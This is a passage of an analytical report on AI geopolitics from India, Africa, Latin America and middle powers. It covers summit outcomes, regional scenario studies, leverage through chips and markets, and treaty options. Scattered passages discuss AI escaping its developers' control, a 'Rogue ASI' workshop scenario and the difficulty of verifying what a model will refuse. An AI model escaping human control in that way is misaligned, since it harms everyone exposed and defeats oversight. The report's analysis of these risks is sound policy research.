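Most of these arguments concern what India should attend to first. They don't show that superintelligence is unlikely, and a country with urgent problems at home could still suffer from a system built in California. Chakravarthy's comparison does bear on the danger itself, but Waslekar and colleagues answer it by citing Chernobyl and Fukushima. Their own case is also thin. They rely heavily on warnings from eminent scientists and say little about when superintelligence might come or how it would escape control. Much of their report is about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, which wouldn't require superintelligence.

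Government policy lies between the two positions. The AI guidelines of November 2025 list loss of human control among the risks, along with deepfakes, discrimination and cyberattacks.

Other Indian foresight work is about daily life. *Human in the Loop*, which Quicksand made with the research group Digital Futures Lab, is a collection of stories about the unintended effects of generative AI in fields such as health care and farming. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work in India*, Nair, Theo and Sen consider possible and desirable futures of work, and point out that social groups have gained unequally from digital technology so far. None of these works follows governments and companies through a chain of dated events. Such a story may exist in Hindi, Tamil or another Indian language without having reached English readers.

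### What the New Delhi summit produced

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began in Britain and the first in the Global South. The British meeting was about safety. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* criticises the later shift in subject to "action" and then to "impact". The Indian government intended this shift. It organised the agenda around seven "chakras", one of which was safe and trusted AI. The others included wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills.

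*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reported that the resulting New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsers at first, including the United States, China, the EU and Britain. The number later rose to 91. The declaration's principles are voluntary, so signing did not bind the United States or China, and their signatures are weak evidence of Indian influence. The summit also set up a Global AI Impact Commons, where countries can copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment asks whether the Commons will help or join a long list of neglected international projects.

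*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that India presented itself as a counterweight to the United States and China, but one participant found Chinese attendance "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. At the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip supplies. This choice of supply partners suggests that India leans toward the United States, and it is better evidence of India's position than the declaration.

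### Market, talent and alignment as levers

A sceptic could accept that India will use a lot of AI and still think it cannot change the outcome. The usual reply is that India has influence through its market, its engineers and its freedom to choose a side, but these sources of influence differ a lot in strength.

India has around 100 million ChatGPT users and is OpenAI's second-largest market, according to ORF Middle East. But Indians pay much less per person than Americans or Europeans. At an assumed average of $10 a year, those users would bring in $1 billion, less than 1 percent of what OpenAI raised in its March 2026 round, so losing them wouldn't stop its research. The Indian market matters more in a contest over whose technology the world adopts, because having more users is part of winning that contest.

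India's engineers give it more leverage now than they will later, because a threat to withhold programmers will become less effective as AI becomes able to do more programming. Walmart, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan all have AI centres in India, and disrupting them would quickly hurt American companies. But Indians would also lose jobs, and companies would put future centres elsewhere. India already loses more AI specialists to other countries than it attracts.

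Taking sides works only if India could plausibly choose either power. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border in 2020, so Washington has little reason to fear that India will join the Chinese camp. In *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, Xavier sees India as the anchor of a democratic alternative to China's technology model, which is hardly a neutral role. India's closeness to Washington hasn't protected it either. In late May 2026 it was among the few countries admitted to Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos, but the American order of 12 June cut off foreigners, four months after India had joined Pax Silica.

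India can depend less on the United States without joining China's side by running open-weight models on its own computers. Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* reports that the government is already moving in that direction, mainly to keep Indian data at home. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but a model that runs on an Indian server needs no further permission from Beijing. It won't match the most advanced models, and new chips would still come from American companies. But if Indian hospitals, banks and ministries could switch to it within days, an American cut-off would do less harm in India and would hand part of a huge market to Chinese technology. Indian negotiators could then ask Washington for guaranteed access or a notice period, and would have something to offer in return.

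## AI futures written from Africa and Latin America

India can bargain with its huge market and millions of engineers. Most countries in Africa and Latin America have much less to offer or withhold, and no company in either region trains a frontier model. Both regions may supply minerals, energy, data or labour for AI, and their people live with its consequences, but they have no control over how frontier models are developed.

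### When an affected party belongs in a scenario

A forecast of which country will build superintelligence first can fairly leave out places that wouldn't change the answer. Leaving them out is harder to justify in a scenario that judges whether an ending is good, or that recommends a policy for the whole world, as *AI 2040* does. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa in the World* puts Africa's share of the world's population at 18.8 percent in 2025 and more than 26 percent by 2050, so nobody can call an ending good for humanity without saying how Africans fare.

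Some of the affected countries also belong in the scenarios as actors. The Democratic Republic of Congo produces most of the world's cobalt and has set quotas on it, and Zimbabwe wants more of its lithium processed at home. Both metals go mainly into batteries, so a Congolese embargo would hurt makers of robots and drones well before it affected anyone training a model, though battery makers could partly switch to designs without cobalt. Such an embargo would change nothing in *AI 2027*, where software decides the outcome within months. It might matter in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, where China pulls ahead by producing more robots and chips.

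The Institute, a think tank based in Pretoria, argues that owning a resource gives African governments bargaining power only when they can credibly withhold access, choose another partner, coordinate with their neighbours or set conditions. Foreign powers can often prevent this by negotiating with one country at a time.

### Four African scenarios to 2050

The Institute for Security Studies' African Futures and Innovation programme has the best-developed set of African scenarios described here. The Institute's *The West and China in Africa's development future* contains an earlier version with forecasts to 2043, which the programme has since extended to 2050. Each scenario combines an assumption about how connected the world remains with one about how seriously governments pursue sustainability. The programme runs each scenario through International Futures, a University of Denver computer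 model that forecasts populations, economies, energy use and other long-term trends.

| Scenario | What happens in the world | Africa's economy in 2050 | Africa's military spending in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable World | Middle powers revive cooperation, and Africa moves towards a common market | Over $17 trillion | 1.2% of GDP |
| Growth World | The United States and China strike a bargain and put growth before equality and climate | Over $13 trillion | 1.3% |
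| Divided World | Nationalism and rival blocs hold back trade | $10.8 trillion | 1.9% |
| World at War | US–China rivalry leads to a series of wars | $9.6 trillion | 5.5% |

In 2025 Africa's economy was worth $3.4 trillion, and military spending was 1.6 percent of that. The Institute considers the present closest to the Divided World.

Even the worst of these futures is mild compared with the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which almost everyone dies in 2030. In World at War, Africa's economy nearly triples by 2050, mostly because of population growth, and the number of Africans in extreme poverty falls from 601 million to 463 million. In the Sustainable World, that number falls to 207 million.

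The Institute for Security Studies' *Global Power Shifts* uses a model that leaves little room for a sudden change in AI. The model represents technology by investment in information and communication equipment. Its main index of national power relies heavily on things that accumulate slowly, such as the number of working-age people who aren't poor, so a country's power rarely changes abruptly. That is sensible for most of history, but it largely rules out an AI takeoff by assumption. If a country built superintelligence in 2028, the model would record only some extra investment in computer equipment. The Institute also says that it can't model leaders' decisions.

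In the Institute for Security Studies' 2026 essay *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, the programme admits that its work has underestimated the pace of AI. Machines eventually do much of the fighting in its World at War scenario, but the Institute concedes that the scenario "does not adequately account for AI systems outside human control". The modellers could test faster progress by letting one country's productivity jump within a year and simulating the effect on African exports. But a future in which every government loses control at once is probably beyond any model built around national economies.

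Other African work gives AI a smaller part or treats the future more freely. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa 2043* compares business as usual with eight scenarios, each for a different sector. The institute also collected young Africans' stories about life in 2050 for its 2025 conference (Institute for Security Studies, 2025). In *When the rules break*, the consultancy africapractice expects Africa to change as much as it did at independence, and thinks AI is speeding up the breakdown of multilateral rules. It insists that how Africa changes "is in our hands", which is hard to reconcile with Africa having no control over the technology.

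### Whether rivalry could make AI safer

Most writers who describe a race between the United States and China consider it dangerous. The Institute's essay argues that close competition could help, because two evenly matched powers have reason to agree on rules.

The argument depends on the two countries being nearly equal. The Institute puts the American lead at seven months, or 2.7 percent in model performance, and calls this parity. But if AI capability doubles every four months, a seven-month lead makes the leader about 3.4 times as capable, and if automated research cut the doubling time to one month, it would be 128 times as capable. The essay predicts that AI will begin improving itself, perhaps as early as 2027. If so, parity might not last long enough for anyone to negotiate a treaty.

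The Institute cites the history of nuclear weapons to support the link between parity and agreement. The only country to use them did so while it had a monopoly. In the Institute's account, once the Soviet Union caught up, fear of mutual destruction prevented their use and eventually led the two powers to agree to treaties and inspections.

The dates don't fit this very well. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and it was still well ahead when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Each side's ability to do the other terrible harm probably mattered more than parity. This partly supports the Institute's case, since China might not need equally good AI to be worth negotiating with. But it would need some way to deter a reckless American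 project, and good models of its own don't provide one.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on loss of control. The threat of retaliation can deter someone from using a nuclear weapon, but when an AI escapes its developers' control, nobody has decided to cause the damage, so there is nobody to deter. Close competition could even make this more likely. In *AI 2027*, people who want to keep using a suspicious model point out that their Chinese rival is only two months behind.

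The Institute also wants to end open-weight frontier models, because terrorists could modify a downloaded copy and nobody could switch it off. The fear is reasonable, but the essay's example, OpenAI, is a poor one because the company keeps its most capable models closed. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so Chinese companies would lose the most from a ban.

African users would also lose protection against being cut off. The essay points out that a closed model has a kill switch. The US government used one against Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. An open model on a server in Nairobi would have kept running. The Institute acknowledges that private control raises "important governance concerns", but doesn't say what African governments should do if an American company or official cuts them off.

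Finally, the Institute wants governments to hold AI companies accountable. Any agreement would need this, because a government can't promise that companies will show restraint unless it can make them do so.

The essay's argument supports a more modest claim than its title suggests, namely that no worldwide limit on AI will hold unless both the United States and China accept it. That would be equally true if the two countries were friends. Their rivalry mainly adds pressure to hurry, though fear of each other might sometimes lead them to negotiate.

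African governments have no part in this plan. The Institute for Security Studies says that Africa's development depends on a stable international system, which it expects Washington, Beijing and the AI companies to provide. Yet its *Africa in the World* lists 54 UN votes, 1.5 billion consumers, minerals and sea lanes among the continent's sources of collective leverage. *Africa's agency in a contested world* uses the same four scenarios to examine which future would let Africans shape events. The rivalry essay does not discuss whether any of that leverage could influence AI.

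### Six risks for the Global South

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) made an earlier and more detailed case for taking advanced AI seriously. The Canadian institute CIGI published it in December 2024. The two lead authors were studying at Cambridge and Harvard, and both had worked with the African research programme ILINA.

They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They identify six risks and connect most of them to a weakness that many poorer countries already have.

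| Risk | What AI could do | Why poorer countries are more exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher economic conditions | Replace offshore office work and, with robots, cheap factory labour | Low wages are their main advantage in trade |
| Deadlier wars | Give small groups autonomous weapons | Wars are more frequent, and foreign powers supply arms to the fighters |
| Lasting dictatorship | Watch everyone cheaply and never disobey an order | Courts, data protection and civil society are often weak |
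| Manipulation | Learn about people and win their trust | People trust technology more and have less schooling |
| Cultural subordination | Spread Western norms through offices and public services | Training data and human feedback represent their cultures poorly |
| Mass death | Pursue goals its developers didn't intend | Everyone is exposed, but richer countries would have received most of the benefits |

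The economic argument is probably the strongest. Companies that moved telephone and computer work to cheaper countries could bring it home and automate it, and robots could later do the same to factory jobs. The cheaper countries would lose export income while AI made the richest economies richer. The forecasts for Indian software workers are based on a similar mechanism.

Abungu and colleagues expected the gap in access to AI to widen as systems became more capable. A month after their paper came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1, and open models have since stayed within months of the frontier. Access to a good model is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2024, but a company in Lusaka may still lack the electricity, hardware or customers to profit from one.

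Their argument about manipulation is less convincing. They cite surveys in which people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trust AI more than people in richer countries do, and research that associates less education with greater belief in misinformation. But that research is about ordinary falsehoods, and an AI much better than people at persuasion might fool educated people just as easily as less educated ones.

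On culture, Abungu and colleagues cite a study which found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave much more secular answers than its predecessor, GPT-3. The researchers attributed the change to training on human feedback. Abungu and colleagues doubt that retraining a model on local data would remove such values, because developers have already taught it which answers are wrong.

The risk of mass death differs from the other five because no local weakness makes it worse. Abungu and colleagues say it would be especially unjust for people to die because of a technology that mostly benefited others. This is a strong reason to give poorer countries a say, though it doesn't show that they could help prevent the disaster.

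They don't expect national laws to help much, because people can get around a block on a foreign service and the computers running it are usually abroad. They advise governments to appoint study groups specifically on highly capable AI and to form coalitions that put pressure on AI companies and Western governments. They repeatedly urge the governments they advise to use their leverage, but never say what that leverage is.

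Some later work has moved in this direction, whether or not the paper influenced it. The New Delhi summit included safe AI among its themes, and a UN-backed commission in Latin America listed AI governance as one of the subjects on which the region should coordinate. The Institute for Security Studies' essay treats uncontrolled AI more seriously than either, but its advice is for the superpowers. None of these is a study group on highly capable AI, though some governments may have set one up without publishing anything.

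### Scenarios from Latin America

That commission worked for the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, known by its Spanish initials, CEPAL. Two former presidents, Michelle Bachelet of Chile and Iván Duque of Colombia, led it for more than a year. CEPAL's *Rupturas y oportunidades* (2026) ("Ruptures and Opportunities") identifies eight breaks with the old world order and describes four directions the world could take:

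- Economic power spreads out, and governments gradually reform international institutions.
- The world divides into spheres of influence, which leaves middle powers few options.
- Two rival economic and technological systems form, and each side presses other countries to join it.
- Coalitions of middle powers partly revive international cooperation.

The commission expects these futures to overlap. They differ in trade, alliances and rules. None depends on how capable AI becomes. Among the eight breaks, AI appears mainly as a source of disinformation that undermines trust and democracy.

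The events in these scenarios would still affect who can use AI. If the world split into two technological systems, a Brazilian ministry running a Chinese open-weight model on American chips might be told by each supplier to stop using the other's product. The region can bargain with its copper, lithium, clean energy and population of more than 660 million, and the commission thinks governments could get more for these assets by acting together. It advises them to avoid rigid alignment with any power.

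García Taboada, Orellano and colleagues (2026) at Universidad Austral in Buenos Aires looked at AI more directly. *Consulta exploratoria a expertos para reflexionar sobre estrategias de IA en Argentina* ("An Exploratory Expert Consultation on AI Strategies in Argentina") used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and later questions build on earlier answers. The first round had five open questions about jobs, weaknesses, risks and government priorities. In the second, experts rated the likelihood and desirability of nine possible developments by 2035 on a scale of 1 to 5.

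| Development in Argentina by 2035 | Probability | Desirability | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI research and innovation | 4.47 | 4.77 | Opportunity |
| Change comparable to the Industrial Revolution | 4.00 | 3.67 | Opportunity |
| A new definition of human work | 3.87 | 3.53 | Necessary |
| Better infrastructure and connectivity | 3.32 | 4.73 | Necessary |
| AI trained on representative Latin American data | 3.03 | 4.43 | Necessary |
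| Solid rules for responsible AI | 2.40 | 4.57 | Necessary |
| A national AI strategy | 2.40 | 4.57 | Necessary |
| Transformation of the labour market | 3.73 | 3.03 | Risk |
| A "digital workforce" | 3.80 | 3.37 | Irrelevant |

García Taboada and colleagues call these developments scenarios, but each is a single statement with no chain of events. They counted anything that scored at least 4 as probable and at least 3.5 as desirable. By that rule, the transformation of the labour market is neither probable nor desirable, so it should be classed as "irrelevant", like the digital workforce. They call it a risk instead, which is sensible but doesn't follow from their method.

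Of the 321 experts invited, only 37 answered the first round of ratings and 30 the second, only two of them from government, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The low probability they gave to a national strategy is more informative, because Argentina published one in 2019 and then didn't keep it up. The experts seem to have more doubts about whether their government will follow through than about the technology.

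Other Latin American work covers whole societies or single sectors. The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, based *Latinoamérica 2050* on fifteen global challenges it had identified. Olavarrieta and Gándara (2025) brought together 25 authors from ten countries and presented three scenarios. In one, Latin America becomes a "great melting pot for humanity". In another, it achieves some successes amid hardship ("flowers in the desert"). In the third, tyranny, oppression, migration and environmental loss devastate the region.

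Education has attracted particular interest. Rivas, Buchbinder and Barrenechea (2023) set out several possible futures for schools and a route for officials to follow in *O futuro da Inteligência Artificial na educação na América Latina* ("The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Education in Latin America"), published in Portuguese and Spanish.

Ruiz-Ruiz, Fernández-Peñuelas and colleagues used a chatbot as their source for a study of how Latin American universities could adopt AI over the next ten years. If Abungu and colleagues are right about whose values such systems carry, the answers may reflect the material the chatbot's developers used more than they reflect Latin America.

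Foreign ideas also spread through ordinary policy reports. *Reporte Futuros 2024* (2025), by Consejo CTCI, a council that advises on science and innovation in Chile, summarises reports by the World Economic Forum, McKinsey, the OECD and others to help Chile plan its own strategy. Another of the council's reports compares eleven international foresight studies. This is an inexpensive way to learn from large institutions, but if they overlook something important to Chile, the council may too.

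### Jobs and infrastructure in place of takeoff

American scenarios are mostly about how fast AI will improve and who, if anyone, will control it. The African and Latin American works are about whether countries in those regions can use AI and who will benefit. The Argentine experts worry about connectivity, education and a government that doesn't follow through. CEPAL's commission worries about slow growth, inequality and weak institutions. Jung and Katz, in *Impacto económico de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* ("The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America"), mention the region's lag in investment and workers' skills in their subtitle. Language matters too, and CEPAL's *ILIA 2025* (2025), an index of AI in the region, presents the regional language model Latam-GPT as a success story.

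One explanation is that these writers have other priorities. About 600 million Africans have no electricity. Power lines will be useful whether AI progress stalls or speeds up, and an energy minister can build them but has very little influence over AI research in San Francisco.

This focus also covers the distribution of wealth, which American scenarios treat too lightly. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* mentions only in passing that foreign aid and a basic income end poverty in developing countries. In the Institute for Security Studies' scenarios, the world economy in 2050 is about the same size in the Growth World as in the Sustainable World, but the Growth World has 315 million more people in extreme poverty, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The modellers built weaker redistribution into the Growth World, so this isn't independent evidence about AI, but it does show that world economies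 of similar size can leave very different numbers of people in poverty.

The other explanation is that these writers pay too little attention to advanced AI. Many plan for 2035 or 2050, and if AI does most intellectual work by 2030, much of that planning will be out of date. The Institute has admitted this about its own scenarios. Abungu and colleagues warned in 2024 that governments had to consider the most capable systems in particular, not just AI in general.

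The Argentine study offers some evidence on which explanation is right. Experts who answered its open-ended question about ethical and social risks mostly mentioned privacy, data use and bias. Most of them had published research on AI or held patents in it, so they had probably heard of loss of control. However, the question was about risks in Argentina, which may have steered them towards local problems. A better test would be to ask the same people how likely they think superintelligence is by 2035, and then what they would want their government to do about it.

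If they thought it likely, the government wouldn't need to give up its other priorities. Countries that depend on offshore office work could ask what would happen to tax revenue, debt payments and jobs if foreign clients automated most of that work within three years. The African Futures programme could use its existing model to estimate some of these effects for each African country. It would have to add the shock to the model, since none of its four scenarios would produce one so sudden.

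## Futures with more than two powers, or with none in charge

Most of the Indian, African and Latin American work described so far assumes that somebody else will build the most advanced AI. In American scenarios, that is usually the United States, followed by China. Many foreign policy experts expect more developers than that. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, reports on a survey of more than 350 of them. It found that 54 percent expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to develop frontier AI by 2035, while 46 percent expected only two or three. Only 10 percent answered near the middle of the scale.

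Part of this disagreement may be about words. Someone thinking of today's best models would expect dozens of builders in 2035, whereas someone thinking of the best models of 2035 might expect two. The survey also counted companies alongside states, so three American developers would count as three builders even though they all answer to one government.

### Builders, blockers and users

The count of AI powers is clearer if the term means a country or group of countries whose developers can train their own model to within a year of the world's best without copying someone else's. The United States and China meet this definition, and no other country clearly does. The one-year limit is arbitrary, and with a six-month limit, only the United States would qualify.

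A country can also block others from building advanced AI without building it itself. The Netherlands could delay both powers through ASML, though no Dutch company is near the frontier. Many more countries can only use AI that they buy from abroad or download.

Writers who see three powers often define a power by the rules it makes. GESDA, a Swiss foundation that tries to anticipate new science, contrasts American, European and Chinese ways of governing AI and warns that they could become incompatible systems. Europe is an equal in that comparison because of its laws rather than the models it builds.

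### Eight Dutch futures to 2040

Clingendael, the Netherlands' institute of international relations, has moved furthest from the usual story of a US–China race. *Middle Power and Powerlessness on a changing World Stage* (Aartsma, Verbossen and colleagues, April 2026), written for the Dutch foreign and defence ministries, describes eight futures. They are based on two uncertainties, whether the world has two poles or many and whether middle powers cooperate. Each of the four combinations has one future about settling conflicts and one about finance.

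| Future | Poles | What happens | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational Diplomacy | Many | Businesspeople take over peacemaking from diplomats | Start-ups use open models, and a language model drafts UN compromises |
| Middle Might Makes Right | Many | The United States and China pull back, and India takes much of Kashmir | None |
| Bipolar Disorder | Two | China founds a rival to the UN | Washington moves to abolish UN bodies that deal with AI rules |
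| Middle Powers in the Great Game | Two | The two powers divide the world, and China gets Taiwan | Only the two powers may have advanced AI |
| Multicurrency Mercantilism | Many | America declines, and regional currency blocs form | None |
| From the Jungle to the High Seas | Many | Both powers turn inward, and states take up piracy and hacking | An AI bubble bursts in 2029 |
| The Great Sell-out | Two | America runs the world's payments, and China lends the money | Almost none |
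| Capital's Punishment | Two | A war over Taiwan splits the world economy | Taiwan's chips are a reason for America to fight |

In the Dutch futures, unlike in *AI 2027*, dozens of countries make choices that matter and AI never becomes especially powerful. Countries rise or fall because of their armies, gold reserves, food and trade, and AI changes the world order most when it disappoints investors. Most of this will be out of date long before 2040 if AI improves as fast as its developers expect, but otherwise these futures are a better guide to the 2030s than any story about superintelligence.

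Aartsma and colleagues also conclude, awkwardly for their own country, that making itself indispensable is a cheap but particularly vulnerable strategy for a small state. In the Great Game future, Taiwan gives American companies access to TSMC's most important intellectual property. China invades three months later, and the United States stays out. In Capital's Punishment, China needs Brazilian soybeans so badly that it puts heavy pressure on Brazil to keep supplying them.

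### A Canadian exercise and four worlds for middle powers

CIGI held its national security workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025, and about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry took part. The organisers started from three uncertainties: how fast AI progresses (with five possible speeds), whether people can control it, and whether many actors, two or only one are at the frontier. They chose five of the 30 possible combinations.

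Two of the five scenarios have AI developers in many countries. In AI Stall, which CIGI considers unlikely, AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2026. In Precarious Precipice, AI keeps improving quickly but doesn't yet match people at everything, and most states have their own models. The other three scenarios have superintelligence. One builder controls it in Hyperpower, two or more do in Hypercompetition, and people have lost control of it in Rogue ASI. The organisers chose extreme cases that governments tend to neglect, which is sensible for a one-day workshop. But none of the five scenarios has many countries with a superintelligence they can control, even though CIGI lists several things that could bring more builders to the frontier, such as stolen models, open weights, strong competition law and easy access to chips.

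*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, October 2026) sorts futures by what they would mean for other countries, using two variables: the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and cheap or open ones. Fast progress with a large gap leads to Chokepoint World, in which one American company or a small group pulls ahead, learns to prevent copying, and sells its best models to very few foreigners. The other three worlds are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

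The frontier premium is a useful addition because a country's problem depends on it. If open models are nearly as good as the best ones, a government mainly has to put them to use, but if they are far worse, it needs a way to make the owner of the best models sell to it. Winter-Levy and his co-authors therefore recommend that countries find a place in the supply chain that others depend on, which they think would help in almost every future.

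### Eighteen combinations

These futures and the earlier scenarios fit into one grid with three dimensions. The first is the number of independent builders: one, two or several. The second is whether the builders control their own chokepoints or someone else could block them. The third is whether outsiders can download the builders' newest models (open), use them only with permission (licensed) or not use them at all (denied). If the builders have different policies, the most permissive one counts. The placements are an interpretation, and none of the writers uses this grid.

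| Builders | Control their chokepoints? | Open | Licensed | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Empty | *AI 2027*, end of the slowdown branch | Hyperpower (CIGI) |
| One | No | Empty | *Europe 2031*, from 2029 | Chokepoint World (Winter-Levy) |
| Two | Yes | Empty | *AI 2040* | Great Game (Aartsma and colleagues); *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* |
| Two | No | The world in late 2026 | The "diffusion race" of Sullivan and Feldman | *AI 2027*, up to the October vote |
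| Several | Yes | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Several | No | AI Stall and Precarious Precipice (CIGI); Multinational Diplomacy (Aartsma and colleagues) | Multipolar World (Centre for Future Generations) | Empty |

*AI 2040* is in a "yes" row only because it assumes that Taiwan and other suppliers will obey. Two futures, Rogue ASI and From the Jungle to the High Seas, don't fit anywhere because the grid has no row for futures in which no builder is in charge.

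Seven cells are empty, and an eighth contains only the present. An empty cell can mean that writers have neglected a future or that the future is implausible. A future counts as neglected if it could come about through steps that each have a precedent or an obvious motive, and as implausible if it needs a step that nobody can explain.

The three empty cells for several self-sufficient builders look implausible before the late 2030s, because they would require at least three complete chip supply chains and no country has even one. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI may widen the gap between great and middle powers, but that the leaders will still depend on outside resources and other countries.

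A single self-sufficient builder would have little reason to publish its best model. Two such builders might publish theirs if each wanted the world to adopt its technology, though this scenario is unlikely.

The most interesting omission is the bottom right cell, where several countries build frontier AI, depend on each other for parts, and agree to keep it from everyone else. Governments that agree on little else have cooperated in a similar way to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. In the Council's survey, 43 percent of respondents thought a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. A bad accident could make such a club seem prudent, though the countries outside it would have much to complain about.

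### Four routes to sovereign AI

Most middle powers can't choose which of these worlds they get, so researchers have looked for strategies that would work in several of them. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026) describes four routes to "sovereign AI", meaning more national control over the AI a country uses.

| Route | Example | What it requires | Main weakness |
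|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, Taiwan | A product that others can't easily replace | The technology or the market may change |
| Align with one superpower | The UAE | Something the superpower wants | The superpower may change its mind |
| Share resources with other countries | The EU | Trust and discipline among the members | Even together they won't match a superpower |
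| Hedge between suppliers | Japan, Singapore | Expert staff who can combine different systems | Every supplier may become suspicious |

Chatham House warns countries that specialise not to sell the assets that give them their advantage. Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which the Chatham House researchers now consider a major strategic loss. Countries that align with a larger power should get the terms in writing and keep enough engineers of their own to be able to end the arrangement if necessary.

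An American order against foreign use of Anthropic's best models briefly tested this advice from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Less than two weeks before the order, the company had extended access to Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls.

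Alignment didn't protect any country during those 19 days. A country that had hedged could at least have switched to an open model. The suspension was too short to show whether specialists such the Netherlands could have used their position as leverage, since withholding chipmaking machines takes much longer to have an effect. The suspension also shows how little foreign governments mattered in the decision. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) attributes the order to domestic worries about cybersecurity and thinks officials never seriously considered its effect on allies.

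### Competing on adoption

In February 2026, four months before the order, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should stop trying to build the best AI, but that they can still win the race to adapt it to their governments and economies. These countries have working institutions and industries to transform, and they don't have to spend huge sums keeping up with the frontier. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* gives examples, including farm work, shipbuilding and personalised health care.

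The Foundation for American Innovation also published the paper and lists four questions it leaves open. What agreements would secure access to foreign AI? How can governments change enough to use it? Which bottleneck in the AI economy could a given country occupy? And how can a state support its citizens if income moves from workers to owners, and from its own economy to the countries that build AI?

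Suppose a country adopts AI so successfully that its companies replace half their office staff. If most of the savings go to American developers as fees, the country may collect less tax even though it has become more productive. Whether that happens depends on the developers' prices, which depend on how much they compete with each other. An adopting country can influence that competition only a little.

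Cristina Caffarra, a critic of the American technology companies, rejects a later version of the strategy, in which Europe would combine its industrial data and skills with American models. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she calls this a recipe for further capture. Her worry is reasonable, because a factory that has handed over its data and rebuilt its processes around one model will find it hard to switch. However, the worry applies more to the choice of supplier than to adoption itself, since a factory keeps more freedom if it adopts a model it can run itself.

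### A joint laboratory or a treaty

The June order moved Leicht closer to the opposite conclusion. He still considers leverage, adoption and access agreements the best approach, but he no longer expects them to work in every future. If frontier AI is decisive and the United States is unreliable, he thinks a country needs a frontier system of its own. In Reed's *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht proposes that allied democracies build one together, which he estimates would cost around $500 billion over four years.

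That is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.6 percent of the combined output of the G7 countries without the United States. It is less than a fifth of what the largest American technology companies expected to spend on compute in 2026, but much of that spending is for serving customers, so the sum isn't obviously too small. Chips are a bigger problem than money, because the laboratory would need hundreds of thousands of them, mostly of American design, and the US government could refuse to license their export. The project therefore makes more sense for a group that includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which could refuse exports of their own in return.

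Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests a smaller group of India, France and Japan, and cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as models. Both show that governments can share the cost and control of a large technical project for decades, but neither is a close match for AI development. Airbus needed about three decades to catch up with Boeing in deliveries, and during that time Boeing's aircraft weren't helping to design better ones, as advanced AI might. CERN has no competitor whose lead could become permanent.

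A treaty would cost much less. CIGI advises other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that the leading AI powers could join later. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines began similarly, with Canada as a leading sponsor. Most of the world's countries have joined it, but the United States and China have not. An AI treaty without them would bind only countries that can't build the systems it restricts.

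Such a treaty could still be useful after an accident, when frightened governments might want rules quickly and would already have a text. More than 70 percent of the Council's respondents thought a serious AI accident would make international rules more coherent. Until then, members could attach the treaty's conditions to things they control, such as chip supplies or permits for data centres.

Forethought proposes that middle powers use their leverage, while they still have it, to ensure that a future superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. The guarantee would in effect be part of the AI's training, so it could outlast the leverage that secured it. But foreign governments would need to inspect the training, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check what an advanced model will refuse to do.

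### Chip suppliers that bargain together

Each of the next four futures is an invented chain of events, starting from something that has already happened or nearly happened.

In 2028 the United States again restricts its newest models to Americans, this time with no end date. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan begin to issue short-term export and servicing permits rather than announce an embargo. The permits lapse if their own citizens lose access to American AI. When Washington threatens Dutch companies with sanctions, the other three delay their paperwork too. American developers have planned years of growth around deliveries from the four countries, so they press the White House to settle, and it agrees to give allies six months' notice before any future cut-off.

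This group would differ from OPEC, where one exporter's oil can replace another's, so a member that stops cooperating undermines everyone. TSMC's factories depend on ASML's machines, so a Dutch delay would still hurt even if Taiwan gave in. But the last country to hold out would receive all the punishment.

Marks points out in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* that no single state can control every chokepoint, and that more governments are learning to use the ones they have. The Forethought essay *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* goes further and proposes that middle powers threaten to side with China. Taiwan could never make that threat credible, and Japan and South Korea probably couldn't either.

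Their need for American protection is also the best reason to think this future won't happen. That dependence would limit the group to small demands, and a notice period may be about the most it could get.

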